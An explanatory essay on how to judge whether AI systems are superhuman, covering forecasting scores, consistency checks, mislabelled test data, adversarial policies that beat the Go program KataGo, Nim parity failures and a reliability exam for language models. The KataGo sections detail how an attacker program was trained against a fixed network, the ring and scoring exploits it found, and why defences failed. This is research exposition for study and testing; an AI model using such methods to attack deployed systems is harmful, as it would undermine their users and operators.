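Systems built specifically for forecasting were already closer to the best human forecasters. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British startup Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Small differences in forecasting skill take many questions to detect because chance affects every outcome. Suppose that each event in a test has a 70% chance of happening, and that one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 80%. The better forecaster's Brier score will be lower by 0.01 on average, but on a single question the difference is either 0.05 in favour of the worse forecaster or 0.15 in favour of the better one. A researcher needs about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Many real questions depend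 on each other, such as two about the same election, so the number would be higher in practice.

Weather forecasting largely avoids this difficulty because forecasts can be checked against new outcomes every few hours, all over the world. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the European weather centre's forecast, the leading physics-based one, on 90% of 1,380 measures. A good record of forecasting political events also takes years to build, and by then the model that made the forecasts is obsolete.

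Nobody knows the best achievable Brier score, because some events can't be predicted no matter how skilled the forecaster is. Comparing scores can therefore show that a machine forecasts better than the best people, but not how much better it could get.

### Consistency checks

Inconsistent answers can also reveal a machine's mistakes before anyone knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr ask a model several questions whose answers must be consistent with one another. If they aren't, at least one is wrong, even if no person can tell which.

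Chess has many pairs of positions that should be given the same value. If one swaps the colours of all the pieces, turns the board around and lets the other side move, the position's value to the player to move should not change. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela, a chess engine far stronger than any person, sometimes gave very different values to equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4's predictions of future sports records could move in an impossible direction. The record for the fastest time in a race can only fall or stay the same, so a forecast for a later year should never be slower than one for an earlier year.

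Their third test was on bail decisions, where people disagree about the right answer. In some cases, a model recommended keeping a defendant in jail but recommended release after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record. Someone with no opinion about the original case can still see that this makes no sense.

Paleka and other colleagues developed the idea further in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measuring the size of an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. A trader could sell the model a 60-cent ticket on each candidate, promising to pay one dollar if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most one dollar, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins. The two probabilities must also be wrong by at least 20 percentage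 points in total, since the true ones cannot add up to more than 100%.

In one study, models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the events had happened. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy, but forecasts still need to be checked against outcomes. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gives probabilities that always add up to 100% for an event happening and not happening, but needs no knowledge of the world to do so. A model could also hold a coherent set of false beliefs and pass every consistency check. Training a model to pass these checks might make it more consistent without making it more accurate.

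### How wrong labels cap a test

Most tests outside games compare a machine's answers with labels, the answers that the test's makers have recorded as correct. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a machine that always gives the true answer scores 95%. A machine that scores higher must be reproducing some of the wrong labels, so near the top of the scale a less accurate machine can get a higher score.

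In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels in a widely used set of ImageNet pictures were wrong. When they compared networks on the mislabelled pictures using corrected labels, some smaller networks did better than larger ones that had scored higher with the original labels. The larger networks had apparently learned more of the labellers' habits.

The effect is most serious when a machine surpasses the experts who wrote the labels. Manheim gives the example of a program that detects cancers too faint for any radiologist to see. Suppose a test contains 1,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. A panel of radiologists correctly labels the 90 cancers it can see and marks the ten scans with fainter cancers as healthy.

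| | Correct by the panel's labels | Correct by what patients develop later |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist who finds the 90 visible cancers | 1,000 | 990 |
| Program that finds all 100 | 990 | 1,000 |

The program raised ten false alarms according to the panel's labels, so it ranks below the radiologist. A year later, the ten patients develop cancers that anyone can see, and the program now ranks above the radiologist. Manheim accepts that such a follow-up would settle the question, but doubts that anyone would bother to do it.

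An easier remedy is to have experts recheck only the scans where the machine disagreed with the label. But this biases the comparison in the machine's favor, because every correction raises its score, while errors that the machine and the label share go unchecked. Researchers can avoid this by also rechecking a random sample of the scans where the two agreed.

### Can superhuman ability go unmeasured?

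Manheim concludes from such cases that people will often lose the ability to tell whether a machine is better than they are just as it approaches the level of the best experts, because most tests outside competitive games depend on human judgment. Developers could keep improving the machine, but nobody could measure how much better it had become. He considers this especially worrying where the abilities are dangerous.

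He allows for exceptions where the answer can be checked, and he expected people to notice when machines proved things that no human could. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 support that expectation. There are also more exceptions than he suggests, because checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it. Test makers can even write questions that they could not solve themselves. For example, someone who multiplies two large prime numbers and asks for the factors already knows the answer, though no one could work it out from the product.

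Manheim's driving example is also weaker than it looks. He doubts that anyone could tell apart self-driving cars that avoid accidents caused by other drivers and those that do not. But Waymo and the IIHS both count crashes regardless of fault, and the IIHS found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often than human drivers were. Manheim is right that these cars keep to the speed limit, so finding out whether they would still be safer than people at higher speeds would require a test track.

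Manheim imagines a medical program that recommends treatments doctors consider harmful but that would work better. Doctors would reject them, so nobody would find out. A randomised trial could test such a treatment without anyone understanding why the program recommended it, because the trial compares what happens to the patients. If the new treatment reduced deaths from 10% to 8%, detecting the improvement would take about 3,200 patients in each group. Getting permission would be harder, since an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a trial of a treatment that every expert expects to do harm. Researchers could start with smaller departures from normal practice, or with animals, but that could take years for each recommendation.

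His argument is strongest for decisions that nobody can repeat and whose results take decades to appear, such as choosing a country's economic strategy. The government can carry out only one plan, and historians may never agree on how the others would have turned out. People may also disagree about what a good result is. Consistency checks can find faults in a machine's advice but cannot show that it is better than the best human advice.

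The same uncertainty can make a machine look better than it is. If a program's advice differs from the experts' and nobody can test it, the advice may reflect something the experts missed, or it may be wrong. A company that sells the program has an incentive to favour the first explanation.

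## Can a superhuman machine still lose to an amateur?

A superhuman Go program can lose to an amateur. A program's rating depends on the opponents it has played, and perhaps none of them tried the one plan that beats it. Researchers trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, which was running at a setting far above human level, yet it lost to human amateurs. A person then learned its strategy by studying its games and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

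### Training a program against one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues call such a strategy an adversarial policy, meaning one that aims to make a particular system fail rather than to play well in general. Their method changes AlphaZero's self-play in two ways. First, the new program, called the adversary, plays its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Second, when it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights.

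The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it first faced early versions from KataGo's training, then later ones, then versions that searched further ahead.

The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the Tromp-Taylor rules an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and most of KataGo's area did not count. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. But the trick was easy to block. When Wang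 and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training computing. It also beat the original, unrepaired version:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
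| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions a move. Searching more positions makes it harder to beat, but searching 10 million takes over an hour a move on a powerful home computer, which is too slow for a normal game.

### The ring

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. A human player would see the danger and save the ring in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before it loses the ring.

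Wang and colleagues looked for where the misjudgement arises in KataGo's network by comparing two positions that differ by a single stone, so that the ring is closed in one and open in the other. The network processed the two positions similarly until its 26th layer, where a few of its internal signals diverged sharply. The comparison shows where the misjudgement arises but doesn't explain why it happens.

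KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network evaluates whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups. It might, for example, pass a count of empty points from each stone to the next. This gives the right total along a line of stones, but on a ring the count could go round and include the same points twice, so a ring with three empty points left might seem to have six.

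### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap himself. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, needed two extra stones when he beat a later KataGo in 2026 with more conventional play.

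Newspapers called Pelrine an amateur, while Wang and colleagues call him an expert. Both descriptions are fair, because in Go an amateur is anyone who is not a professional. No one has shown that beginners can beat KataGo this way, although they can beat the adversary.

Other Go programs share the weakness. People used the ring to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary adapted less well, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because its search kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made instead of those its opponent actually made.

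No single Elo rating can predict the adversary's results against both KataGo and amateurs. Its 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, which is itself far above any amateur's, yet amateurs beat the adversary.

A program's average-case performance is its result over the opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case performance is its result against the opponent most able to beat it. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary players and 2.7% against players who know the trick. If one opponent in a thousand knows it, KataGo wins 99.8% of all its games. If half of them know it, KataGo wins about 51%. The program is the same in both cases, so an average is of little use unless one also knows who the opponents were.

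### Three attempts at a defence

After the attack became known, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a person can explain to a novice how to avoid the trap.

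| Defence | Against the original ring attack | Against the best new ring attack, at 65,536 positions a move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on constructed positions | No losses | Lost 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Few losses | Lost 42% |
| A different type of network | Lost 2.5%, at 512 positions a move | Lost 78% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on many more ring positions than the version Wang and colleagues beat. The new adversary used a larger, longer ring. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. It led KataGo to give away two stones, apparently to capture one in return. The rule against repeating an earlier board position made that recapture illegal, and a group that KataGo had treated as dead survived. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched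 more.

**Repeated training.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this cycle nine times. Each KataGo learned to beat the attacks it had seen, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against the last KataGo, using a ring of stones around a very small group. They also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so the defence made attacks trained with little computing less effective.

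Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. If the ring worked against them because they process the board locally, a vision transformer might be immune, since it can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with enough search. It won two of three games against professionals, but it was also vulnerable to the ring.

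A person would see these rings as small variations on one idea, but the networks evidently learned only the variations they had trained on. With the convolutional design ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot won't exploit it. Their experiments don't establish this, since every program they tested learned by self-play and used a deep network. Training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, might work better.

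### A game with a known solution

Go is too complex for anyone to know the best move in most positions, but anyone can calculate the best move in Nim. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the best move, write each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, some move makes every column even, and that move wins. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

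| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the column totals are odd. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, which leaves two (0010 in binary) and makes the totals 0, 2, 2 and 4, all even.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a program to play Nim using AlphaZero's method. In one position, its policy network gave 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, a losing move, and four million simulations did not correct the mistake. After training on games that started with five heaps, the value network correctly predicted the winning side in 90% of positions. Its accuracy was just over 60% with six heaps and about 50% with seven, no better than guessing. Even so, the seven-heap program's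 rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

The difficulty is parity, the question of whether a number is odd or even. If 20 fair coins are tossed and laid in a row, someone who sees 19 of them still has no idea whether the number of heads is odd, because the last coin decides it. In Go, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess at who is ahead. A network learns by small corrections, giving more weight to any feature that goes with the right answer more often than not. Go has many such features, but no group of 19 or fewer coins gives any clue to the parity of the row, so the network has nothing to start from.

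Self-play makes this worse. Early in training, the last blunder often decides the game, so many lost positions enter the training data as wins. Poor estimates misdirect the search, and the search then gives the network poor moves to copy.

Zhou and Riis ran two more tests with five heaps. In the first, they replaced the networks with a table that stored each position separately. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network did, but it was no better at predicting the winner. In the second, they gave each player separate heaps. Parity doesn't matter in this version, because the best plan is to take one counter at a time, and the same kind of network learned to do so within ten rounds. Together, the tests suggest that parity caused most of the trouble.

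They do not claim that the method can never master Nim, and a network that ignores the order of the heaps might do better than theirs. The seven-heap program was bad at a game that a person can learn to play perfectly from one rule, whereas KataGo is a superhuman program with a rare weakness. But similar gaps turn up in strong programs too. In a game against Stockfish, the chess program Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves and could not find it even after searching a million positions.

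### Easy questions, sixteen times

Language models can prove famous theorems and still miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model got a whole family of questions right every time. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a family counts only if all sixteen answers are correct, four for each variant. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%.

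If a model gets each answer wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is

(1 − e)^n

For Astra, e is 0.022, so if its errors were independent, the chance of sixteen right answers would be 0.978^16, or about 70%. Its actual score was much higher because its errors were concentrated in a small share of the families, and it answered the rest reliably.

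If the errors were independent, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate from 2.2% to about 0.14%. When a model keeps failing on the same question, voting does little, but people can learn which kinds of question to avoid. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

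Long tasks are even more demanding. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors are independent and can't be corrected, a model that is 96% accurate at each step will fail more than half the time on tasks of 17 or more steps. At 98% accuracy, the threshold is 35 steps. To complete a 100-step task nine times out of ten, a model could make only about one error per thousand steps. Agents that check their work can do better, because they may notice an error before it spoils the result.

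The exam does not show that people are more reliable than models. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, and this does not show how they would have done over sixteen answers. The choice of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it and at least three of four raters had answered it correctly. The scores therefore measure performance on known weak spots, and a model's error rate on everyday questions may be much lower.

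### Is "superhuman" the wrong word?

The attack on KataGo started an argument about whether to call the program superhuman. Tseng and colleagues cite a post on the forum LessWrong titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Wang and colleagues kept the word "superhuman" in the title of their own paper.

The case against calling KataGo superhuman is that a Go player has to be able to beat any opponent, and the ring attack uses only legal moves from an empty board. If a world champion lost with nine extra stones, and then lost the same way the next day, people would conclude that the champion had never understood how groups live and die. A human champion would also learn from the first defeat, whereas KataGo needed new training and still lost to variations of the attack. If "better than the best humans" means that no human can beat the program, KataGo did not meet that standard.

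Those who still call KataGo superhuman reply that the word has always described ordinary play. KataGo's moves were just as strong the day after the attack became public, and professionals still had good reason to study them. Almost any program that plays imperfectly will lose to some opponent, so if "superhuman" meant having no weaknesses, it would apply only to programs for solved games such as draughts. Human champions have also never faced an equivalent test, because nobody can make an unchanging copy of a champion and play millions of games against it to look for a flaw. This last argument is weaker in Pelrine's case, because he needed no such access once he knew how the attack worked.

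Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every position that can arise. In a game of Nim that starts with one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one, a program can be a champion by memorising one move, taking the heap of two, because every later move is forced. To be an expert, it would have to choose correctly between taking one counter and taking two from that heap for any number of single heaps, which again depends on parity. KataGo is not even a champion, because the adversary beats it from the normal starting position.

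Both sides agree on what KataGo can do, so the choice of word matters mainly because of what people infer from it. Someone who uses KataGo to review her own games needs good average play and can ignore the ring trick, but someone who bets on KataGo against strangers has to assume that they know it. The same distinction applies to Waymo's crash record, which covers ordinary traffic and is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody deliberately tried to make the cars crash.

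The choice also determines what evidence a developer needs. A match against the best players can support a claim about ordinary play, but for a claim about the worst case, the developer needs people to try to break the system and has to report how much computing and access they had. Never losing to the original adversary would have been poor evidence of worst-case performance for the KataGo that went through nine rounds of training, since a new attack needed less than 5% as much computing as the defence.
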